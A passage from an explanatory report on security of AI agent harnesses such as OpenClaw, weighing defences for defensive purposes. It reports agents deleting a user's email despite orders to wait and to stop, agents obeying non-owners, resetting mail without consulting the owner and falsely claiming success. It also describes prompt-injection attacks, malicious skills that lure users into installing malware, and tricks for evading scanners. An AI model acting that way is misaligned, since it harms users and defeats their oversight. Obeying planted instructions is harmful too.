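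Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks on an older model: 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. The formula would predict about 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. If so, an attacker gains more from trying many targets than from retrying the same one.

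Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can learn from each failure. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models on 248 simulated cases each and revised the injected text after every failure. The starting texts succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, and revisions raised the total to 635. Attacks succeeded in 86 of the 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and in 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

An attacker normally can't see how a stranger's agent responds to hidden instructions, but can test them on a private copy because OpenClaw's code is public and anyone can use the popular models. The victim might then receive only one email, containing the version that worked. The attack could still fail if the victim's model, skills or settings differ from the copy's.

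Reports of actual harm remain fairly rare, which is some reassurance, though the user in HiddenLayer's demonstration would have had little reason to report anything. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security non-profit OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in its latest list of risks for applications built on language models.

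### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against VeriGrey, using GPT-4.1 and about a third of the AgentDojo tasks. They measured how well each defence worked and how much it interfered with ordinary work.

| Defence | User tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacker goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 65.2% |
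| Marking tool results as data | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Stopping the agent when a detector finds an injection | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| Choosing the permitted tools in advance | 81.7% | 17.4% |

**Telling the model that content is data** adds little to the agent's cost or running time, but it did little against VeriGrey. OpenClaw puts markers around some outside text, including Gmail messages and fetched web pages. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw removed exact copies of these markers from the text but left near copies, which an attacker could use to make the untrusted part seem to end early. Even flawless markers would work only if the model followed them, and the same is true of OpenWorker's instruction to treat outside material as untrusted.

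Other instructions worked better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested defences on command-line tasks, using cases in which attacks often worked. Stronger safety instructions cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, though some models then completed fewer tasks. Much of the difference is probably because *INFUSE* used a prepared set of attacks, whereas VeriGrey kept rewriting its messages with the defence in place, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

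**Training.** OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that invents injections, which OpenAI uses to train its other models to resist them. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improvement to this method. It also says the training preserves the model's ability to do legitimate work. The main drawback for someone running OpenClaw or OpenWorker is a narrower choice of models. A person who picks a local model to keep documents away from a provider may get one that is easier to hijack. However, in *LivePI*, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 followed fewer injections overall than GPT-5.3-Codex.

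**Filters.** A filter checks incoming text before the model acts on it. The detector in the table stopped many attacks, but it mistook harmless text for an attack so often that the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell from 85.0 to 50.4 percent. With the filters that Nguyen and colleagues tested, attacks still succeeded about 44 percent of the time. Developers had built those filters to catch unsafe chat messages, but an injection may look like a routine note about a file. Adding any filter to OpenClaw was also awkward in February, because text could reach the model by several routes and no single point in the code handled all of them.

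**Limiting what untrusted text can influence.** The last defence in the table has the model list the tools it needs before reading any outside text, then blocks the others for the rest of the task. It stopped the most attacks and reduced usefulness by only about three percentage points. It worked less well in Gemini CLI, where VeriGrey still achieved five of ten attacker goals, down from nine. Blocking other tools does little good if the task requires the shell, which can do almost anything. OpenClaw would have the same problem because many of its tools are shell commands.

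Zhao and colleagues combined a simple text filter with code that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack in *LivePI* succeeded. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the code interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls, sending eight for review and blocking one. However, the researchers wrote seven of the code's rules specifically for the resources in their test, such as the cryptocurrency wallet. They also counted an attack as stopped once it reached human review, so the result holds only if the reviewer would have rejected every attack sent to them.

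Nguyen and colleagues also mention two stricter designs, plan-then-execute and context isolation. For the client meeting, a plan-then-execute agent would plan to read the email thread, change the calendar and reply to the client, all before opening the thread. The plan would then have no step for a planted request to forward the price offer. With context isolation, a separate model could read the thread and return only a proposed time, so the model choosing the actions would not receive the stranger's sentence.

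Both designs give up some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful. If the client wrote that a colleague also had to attend, the planned agent could not check the colleague's calendar without a new plan, and the isolated one might never learn about the colleague. Neither design guarantees correct details, since the planted text could still supply a false time or a false address for the reply, as in the recipient swaps that worked so well against GPT-5.2. A harness could prevent such swaps by accepting addresses only from the user's request or contact list, but it would then have to ask the user whenever a client wrote from a new address.

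## Malicious add-ons on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry

OpenClaw users also deliberately give their agents strangers' instructions when they install skills, which most people get from ClawHub. In late January 2026, attackers started publishing skills there that tricked users into installing password-stealing software. Within a week, there were hundreds of these malicious skills.

### What a skill package can do

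A skill has a SKILL.md file, which contains its instructions and details such as the programs it needs, and can also include scripts and other files. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, reports in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that many skills also have set-up steps in which the user downloads a program or pastes a command into a terminal, and that users learn to trust these steps.

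A malicious skill can do harm through its text as well as its code, unlike an ordinary software library, where the harm has to be in the code. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw puts a skill's text into the model's input without separating it from the instructions of the person who runs the agent. A stranger's skill therefore gets more trust than a stranger's email, which the harness labels as a tool result. The version they studied also didn't check signatures to confirm who had written the files.

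A skill's scripts run with whatever access the agent has. The agent may install the skill itself, since this takes a single command. Koi Security, whose audit first showed the scale of the problem, wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that regularly picked up new skills from ClawHub. When an agent installs skills this way, the model may read SKILL.md before any person does. According to the community guide *ClawHub*, users can now have OpenClaw run their own checking program before every installation. If the program returns no result, the installation fails.

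### The audit that found 341 malicious skills

Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) covers all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classifies 341 of them, or 12 percent, as malicious. The researcher Oren Yomtov worked with the OpenClaw agent and personally validated every finding.

Koi does not formally define "malicious", but it has strong evidence against the 335 skills it attributes to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. These skills used nearly identical tactics to get users to install a separate program. Koi followed the macOS instructions to the final download and identified it as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. VirusTotal also identified it as that program, and 16 antivirus engines flagged the file. Koi explains less about how it cleared the other 2,516 skills, so its count of 341 malicious skills is best read as a minimum.

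The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section claimed that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users had to download a ZIP file and open it with a password from the instructions. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the file's contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into their terminal, where it downloaded the malware from the attackers' server.

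The Mac program stole saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes. On a machine that runs OpenClaw, either program could also take the keys that give the agent access to the user's accounts.

Cryptocurrency tools were the most common disguise, but 17 skills were disguised as tools for connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar, Sheets and Drive. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

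Three of the six skills outside ClawHavoc also relied on a fake helper program. Two others contained working code for searching a prediction market, but an instruction hidden around line 180 gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The sixth claimed to be a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious installation steps would have missed the last three.

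### Why the counts differ

The 12 percent is a share of listings, so it is a poor measure of the chance that a user installed a malicious skill. One publisher, hightower6eu, uploaded most of the malicious skills, many of them near-identical copies, including 28 versions of an "auto-updater". OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) attributes 354 of its 386 malicious skills to this publisher and reports almost 7,000 downloads of the publisher's skills. The number of infected computers is unknown, because some downloads may have come from researchers or automated tools, and not everyone who downloaded a skill would have followed the set-up steps.

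OpenSourceMalware's total is higher than Koi's partly because OpenSourceMalware kept adding skills until February 3. Its total also includes both skills by the publisher danman60, although its own table lists one as not malicious. VirusTotal found 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone while that publisher was still uploading more.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than double the earlier number. The registry had also grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8 percent. An article that gives only the count or only the share can make the problem seem to be growing rapidly or fading.

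SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports a still higher count, 1,184, from the Chinese security company Antiy. The security company Bitdefender classified about 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks as malicious. These figures depend on when each company looked, which skills it examined, whether it kept counting skills that ClawHub had already removed, and how it defined "malicious". VirusTotal, for example, separates deliberately malicious skills from those that are dangerous because of careless programming, such as a password left in the code. A count that included both would be much higher.

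### The fake finance skill in issue 5675

The user JordanPrater published a skill named yahoofinance, which someone reported as issue 5675 on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Suwansathit and colleagues use the skill as an example of how a skill can attack the user without breaking into anything.

The skill's SKILL.md claims that looking up share prices requires a tool called "openclawcli". The name makes the tool sound like part of OpenClaw, but the download came from an unrelated GitHub account. The skill had no finance function at all. An attack would go like this:

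1. The user installs the skill and asks the agent for a share price.
2. OpenClaw loads SKILL.md into the model's input as trusted instructions.
3. The model tells the user to install the missing tool first.
4. The user trusts the agent and follows the instructions, which run the attacker's program.

The paper's abstract describes the attack as happening entirely within the model's context, but in this sequence the damage happens when the user runs the program. An approval gate can't stop that, because the user runs the program outside OpenClaw and there is no tool call to block. If the agent ran the Mac command itself, a gate could show the command to the user, though OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval by default.

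A scan of the package would also have found very little, because the malware was on other sites. VirusTotal saw this with a similar "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, although several flagged the Windows program it told users to download.

JordanPrater had published 16 of the skills on OpenSourceMalware's list, and the account later disappeared from ClawHub.

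### From open publishing to checks before release

The project was slow to respond at first. OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Steinberger replied that there was too much else to do. After ClawHub deleted some of the publishers, most of the malicious skills were still in the project's GitHub repository.

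Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. Besides its antivirus engines, VirusTotal used a language model to read the whole package and summarise what it would do. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. VirusTotal also rescanned every active skill daily. But the first scan began only after the publisher released the skill.

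Since October 13, ClawHub has checked each version before releasing it. As of November 2026, the process works like this:

1. The publisher signs in with a GitHub account that is at least 14 days old.
2. ClawHub checks the name, version and files, then holds the release as pending. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, users cannot find or install it during this time.
3. TruffleHog, a tool that looks for exposed passwords and keys, and ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, examine the exact files.
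4. If the checks find malicious content, time out or fail repeatedly, ClawHub does not publish the release.
5. Each published skill has a public audit page with a status, a risk level and any findings.

The account-age rule does little to stop attackers, who can create accounts two weeks in advance. Holding releases back until they are scanned helps more, because users could no longer download hightower6eu's copies before the scan.

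OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that a skill's status and its risk level measure different things. A skill that posts to the user's social media might have the status "Review" and a medium risk level because it has power over an account, even if it isn't malicious. OpenClaw's installation command refuses releases marked as malicious, but for those marked "Review" it prints a summary and continues. If an agent runs the command, the user may never see that summary. ClawHub doesn't scan skills from some other sources, such as the directory skills.sh.

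Signed-in users can report a skill, and moderators decide how to respond. ClawHub used to hide skills automatically after enough reports, until a security advisory showed that four ordinary accounts could hide any skill, including official ones. Moderators can now hide or remove listings and ban publishers, who can appeal, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

Removing a listing doesn't repair a computer that has already run the malware. Some of the early "auto-updater" skills set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attackers' server after users deleted the skills.

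### What the scans catch and miss

Antivirus engines are good at recognising known malware if the package contains it. A language model can also detect instructions in SKILL.md for the user to run a program from an unknown account. ClawScan compares a skill's stated purpose with the access it requests and the contents of its files. This is a sensible test because many legitimate skills need passwords or shell commands, and a ban on those would block them too.

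Even so, some fairly obvious attacks got through. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets, and used the same fake "Prerequisites" as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and had returned no result for the other by mid-May. The lure was in plain text and Koi had described it more than three months earlier, so the scanners should have caught it.

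Another skill, omnicogg, had its malicious command at the start of a README file, followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal found nothing malicious. In principle, a registry can easily fix this by refusing files that a scanner can't read. ClawHub now refuses compiled Python files because one of its scanners can't inspect them.

The last two skills contained no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers but told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and always use the links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without releasing a new version for ClawHub to scan. The other, letssendit, told agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before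 the agents received any.

Skills like these contain nothing for an antivirus engine to detect, and OpenClaw acknowledged in February that malicious instructions in plain language would not trigger a virus signature. A model reading the text might flag them, but it would have to judge whether a user would mind, and advice that earns a commission is legal and common. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub removed them all and banned their publishers.

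ClawHub's audit page for Openwork, a skill unrelated to Ng's OpenWorker, lists conflicting scan results. All 66 antivirus vendors rated the skill clean, but SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, warned that it lets an agent post jobs, hire others and spend funds with "No human approval needed". SkillSpector also found that the skill downloads new instructions for itself from the web, so the agent may later follow text that ClawHub never scanned. A model-based scanner can catch what antivirus software misses, though the attacker's text may mislead it too.

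ClawHub's documentation gives no error rates. Unit 42's five skills show that the scanners missed some attacks, but not what share they missed. OpenClaw expected some false alarms when scanning began, and its moderation rules allow a hold to be lifted after a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flagged even 2 percent of the roughly 9,900 skills that Koi had not found malicious by mid-February, releases of about 200 skills could be held up. Technical failures can also block a release. OpenClaw's documentation mentions a single-file skill of under 8 kilobytes whose scan timed out.

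### OpenWorker's limit on installed personas

In OpenWorker, installable roles called personas cannot lower the risk class of their own tools. This safeguard works even if nobody notices that a persona is malicious. In OpenClaw, a skill uses whatever permissions its agent already has.

OpenWorker's rule would help if a persona told the agent to run the Mac command from the finance skill, because in the default mode the user would see the command on a card. The rule would not help if the persona persuaded the user to paste the command into a terminal, or if it recommended a bank to earn a commission, because neither needs a tool call. It also would not help if the persona had set its default mode to `auto`, but OpenWorker could fix this by letting only the user turn that mode on.

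## The OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's email

An agent can do damage without a malicious skill or any other attack. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email after she told it to wait for her approval. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the post drew close to 10 million views. Yue's job is to make AI systems do what people intend, which helps explain the attention.

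### Four ignored messages

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison reproduces her explanation on his blog and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent was running shell commands that searched her Gmail account. One command had the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list of ones to keep. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

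At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

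### How certain the account is

The evidence for the story is Yue's posts and screenshots. TechCrunch could not independently verify it (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*), and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. But Yue had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing mistake, and the screenshots are detailed, so the main events are credible.

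Sources disagree on how much email Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 messages, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says the agent deleted the entire inbox, which is more than Yue reported. The comments in the screenshot mention moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

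Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older material with a summary. Yue concluded that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. This is plausible, and it would explain why the problem had not appeared in weeks of practice, since a small inbox might never have filled the window. It is still an inference, because confirming it would require seeing the summary.

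The agent's own explanation doesn't establish whether it had lost the instruction. Gadget Review's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* quotes its reply to Yue: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Although this seems to suggest that the instruction wasn't lost, Yue's message had already mentioned the missing approval, and a model can produce an agreeable answer whether or not the original instruction is still in its input.

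Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. OpenClaw had a stop command, which ended a run when the user sent the word "stop" by itself. Yue's messages all contained other words, so the harness would have treated them as ordinary conversation. They may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, though this is a guess.

The next day's version, 2026.2.24, recognised more stop phrases. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), these include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the phrases match her messages so closely that the incident probably prompted the change. "Stop don't do anything" is not listed. Strict matching keeps a request such as "stop by the client's page and check the address" from ending a task, but it also requires a panicking user to type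 a recognised phrase.

### A request in the chat and a check in the code

Yue's instruction to wait was a sentence in the model's input, so it could work only if it stayed there and the model applied it correctly at every later step. Even without compaction, the model might have mistaken her approval of one batch of deletions for approval of the next.

An approval gate applies whether or not the user's instructions are still in the model's input. If Yue had set OpenClaw to ask before running commands, it would have needed her approval for the first deletion. OpenWorker's default mode would also have required approval, provided that the deletion tool had the right flag.

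After the incident, the agent saved Yue's request as a permanent rule in MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file. The Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that text in this file survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the model can still fail to follow it or edit the file.

An approval gate could still have failed if Yue had put the whole mail program on an allowlist to avoid approving every search. Separate tools for searching and deleting would let a user allow searches while still requiring approval for deletions.

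### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Yue's case is one person's report, but researchers have seen similar failures in agents they set up themselves. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use email and Discord, and had long-term memory and unrestricted shell access. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly resisted.

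In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup instead. It asked the researcher to confirm and went ahead without consulting its owner, who should have made the decision and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners unless the requests looked openly harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got Ash to share the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email but revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole message.

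Impersonating the owner could work too. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash detected the account's different permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files. A harness that compared user IDs in code would have rejected the impostor in both channels.

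The agents also wrongly reported success. Ash said it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website because the reset had affected only the local mail software. In another test, a user asked Ash only to monitor a file, and Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, then announced "Setup Complete!" The harness can reduce such errors by checking the result, such as by looking in the mailbox after a deletion. Ahmed reports that after Yue's incident, the researcher Kate Crawford called for an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions, so that companies could not simply blame the algorithm.

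The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often agents fail. The researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and they had removed restrictions that a careful owner might keep. The agents resisted some determined attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a trick using fake administrator tags, and another would not forge an email's sender. But their behaviour was inconsistent. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira, both running Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model will refuse a request just because one agent running it did.

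### How carefully people read approval prompts

A gate that asks the owner for approval would have prevented the mail reset and the email theft only if the owner had read the requests and refused them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them, because most of the commands were probably harmless and users were right to approve them.

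Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, as you would expect if approving had become a habit.

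The testers had less to lose than Yue because they were not working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify having software review actions by default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The rate could be better for office work, since a card showing an email's recipient and text is easier to judge than a shell command.

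Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, it showed `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. Some reports belong to both groups.

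These reports cover only cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented harm. They do suggest that it's risky for a harness to learn permissions from a user's clicks, because someone who approves ten emails in a hurry hasn't necessarily agreed to an eleventh. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

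### Fewer prompts, better aimed

Asking people to approve a whole plan instead of each step interrupts them less. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the order of the work. Plan approval suits Yue's task because the agent could have listed the messages it wanted to delete, and the harness could have allowed it to delete only the ones she ticked.

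Another option is to let software review routine actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous. It stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. Having the testers review every command as well would have caught only six more.

The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

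A similar classifier might not have saved Yue's email. It checks an action against the user's messages, so it could have helped only if the harness had kept her original instruction for it after compaction removed that instruction from the main model's input.

The harness could also ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tools into five levels of reversibility, with rules that also consider a call's arguments. They applied their system to recordings of earlier agent runs. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the system would have asked for approval of that action. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have made nine more approval requests than the simpler rule.

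That is a small drawback, but the test covered only 29 attacks and did not measure whether a person would have refused. The labels are also uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with AI assistance matched the system's own.

Cutting approval prompts too far can be risky because steps that each look harmless can add up to something the user would forbid, such as collecting client addresses in one step and posting the file in another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links the current request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. Agents also usually look for another route after a denial, so if a user refuses to let an agent email a file, the harness should still ask before the agent uploads it to a public website.

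The evidence suggests that an office agent should show its user a few detailed confirmation prompts rather than many vague ones. It should ask before messaging other people, permanently deleting anything or making a large batch of changes. It rarely needs to ask before searching a folder or saving a draft.

### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if an inverse action *a*⁻¹ can return the outside world to its state before *a*. Few office actions fit this definition perfectly.

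| Action | How to undo it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Delete the draft | Very little, if nobody else can see it |
| Moving an email to the trash | Move it back | The mail service may have emptied the trash |
| Moving a meeting | Restore the old time | Guests may have received a notice of the change |
| Overwriting a document | Restore an earlier version | Nobody may have saved one |
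| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient may already have read or forwarded it |

The harness can make more actions reversible by saving a copy first. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that does this before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a database. The copy can be restored even if every earlier safeguard has failed. A copy cannot undo a sent email or a published message, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside services. Restoring an old copy of a document also erases any edits a colleague has made since the agent changed it.

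*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an action log with an undo button beside each reversible step. If a step can't be undone, the interface should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. The guide also suggests a dry run, in which the agent shows its planned changes before making any. The harness has to produce the log, because Ash wrongly reported that its deletion had succeeded.

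Leaks are easy to overlook in such a scheme because they may change nothing in the user's files. When Ash handed over the 124 email records, every message stayed in the mailbox, so there was nothing to restore. A harness should therefore treat showing private data to an outsider as irreversible, even if the tool only reads data.

A gate that covered only irreversible actions would have let Yue's agent move every old message in her inbox to the trash without asking, because each move is reversible. She could probably have restored the messages, but only if she noticed before the trash emptied, and she would have had to separate them from those she had deleted on purpose. A limit on the number of deletions per run would have stopped the agent much sooner.

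## Sandboxes and separate accounts as limits outside the agent

An approval gate works only if the user reads the request, and even the best models sometimes follow planted instructions. Limits enforced by the operating system, the network or the mail provider still apply when both the user and the model fail to stop an attack. A user can run the agent's commands in a sandbox or on a separate machine, restrict the network addresses it can reach, give it credentials that allow only certain actions, or give it its own accounts.

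Suppose again that an outsider has added a line to the client's email thread and the model follows it. The line might tell the agent to run a command that steals files from the computer, or to forward the latest price offer to the outsider, and these two attacks need different defences.

### What a sandbox stops in the client example

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's commands can reach. OpenClaw's standard sandbox is a Docker container, which has its own files but shares the core of the computer's operating system. By default, commands in the container have no network connection or administrator rights and cannot change its system files, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

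If the planted line tells the agent to run a command, the command can't read the user's SSH keys or documents, and it has no network connection to send anything out. HiddenLayer's attack would have failed at its first step, downloading a script.

If the line tells the agent to forward the price offer, the sandbox may make no difference. The gateway, its credentials and its connections to chat services stay outside the container, so when the model sends a message through one of those connections, the gateway delivers it as usual.

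Some agents reach mail through shell commands instead, as Summer Yue's did. In the default container, those commands would have failed because it has no network access. Her email would have been safe, but the agent couldn't have suggested what to delete. For that, she would have had to give the container network access and a Gmail credential, which would also have allowed the deletion commands to work.

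A virtual machine or a spare computer can run the whole harness, including the gateway. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends this for an agent shared within a company. It also advises a separate browser profile and separate accounts, with no sign-in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. An attacker who takes over such a machine can't read the files on the user's laptop. But Yue's email was on Google's servers, so it made no difference which computer her agent ran on.

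Sandboxes also have flaws, such as the file races that Cyera found. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes another race that let attackers read files outside the sandbox. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.31. OpenClaw's older *Sandboxing* page says the feature is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits the damage.

### Why OpenClaw 2.0 leaves the sandbox off

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, introduced a sandbox for untrusted code. Its use is narrower than the name suggests. According to the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw uses the sandbox to prepare code from outside contributors. OpenClaw also no longer automatically runs a repository's Git hooks, which are scripts triggered by version control actions. Both changes help a developer whose agent works on a stranger's code.

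For other work, the notes state that "Direct execution remains the default", and the current documentation describes the same default. So when a user asks OpenClaw to move a meeting, its commands run on the user's machine without a sandbox or an approval prompt. Users can run `openclaw sandbox explain` to see which restrictions apply to their installation.

The maintainers' reason is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. OpenClaw's vision statement calls security "a deliberate tradeoff" and promises strong defaults "without killing capability". Sandboxing does limit what the agent can do. Without a network, a command in the container can't install missing software, and the standard container lacks Node, a program some skills need. A newcomer who ran into these limits might conclude that OpenClaw was broken.

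Critics reply that many people use OpenClaw in settings it wasn't designed for. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* accepts the single-user design for an assistant on the user's own machine but calls it a security failure in an organisation. The maintainers hardly dispute this, since they tell companies in their documentation to configure stricter settings.

The default, an unrestricted shell on the user's computer, is harder to defend for the single user it was meant for. Even when the operator can be trusted, the text the agent reads may not be, and HiddenLayer's attack needed only a trusted user who asked for a summary of a web page. The default also doesn't fit the advice in OpenClaw's own trust model to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage this could do.

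OpenClaw already has a compromise, a mode called `non-main` that sandboxes group chats and other sessions but not the owner's main chat. If it were the default, it would contain commands from strangers in a group chat without disrupting the owner's work. It wouldn't protect an owner who asked for a web page summary in the main chat.

### OpenShell and lists of permitted destinations

An agent that runs with the user's privileges can edit its own settings, as Eykholt and colleagues warned. OpenShell, open-source software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of OpenClaw's optional sandboxes. It avoids this problem by enforcing its rules from outside the agent. NVIDIA previewed it in March 2026 and relaunched it on September 28 as part of a larger product, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026).

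NVIDIA's documentation describes OpenShell's rules for files, network connections and processes. OpenShell fixes the file rules when it creates the sandbox, so a planted instruction can't get the model to widen them during a task. The network rules can change while the agent is running. NVIDIA says OpenShell updates its rules as developers grant approvals, and logs every decision to allow or deny an action. Updating rules this way is convenient, but a user who approves requests in a hurry can allow a connection that could leak data.

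In the client example, the network rules might permit only the mail and calendar services. The agent then couldn't leak the price offer by putting it in a web address on the attacker's site, a method that OpenWorker's network guard doesn't stop. It could still forward the offer by email, because the mail service is permitted and delivers to anyone.

Data can also leave through other permitted services. *Information Disclosure*, a set of security notes on one OpenClaw installation, describes a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic to all but listed services. The notes acknowledge that an agent with access to Anthropic's servers can send data there. An attacker might collect that data by planting the key to their own Anthropic account.

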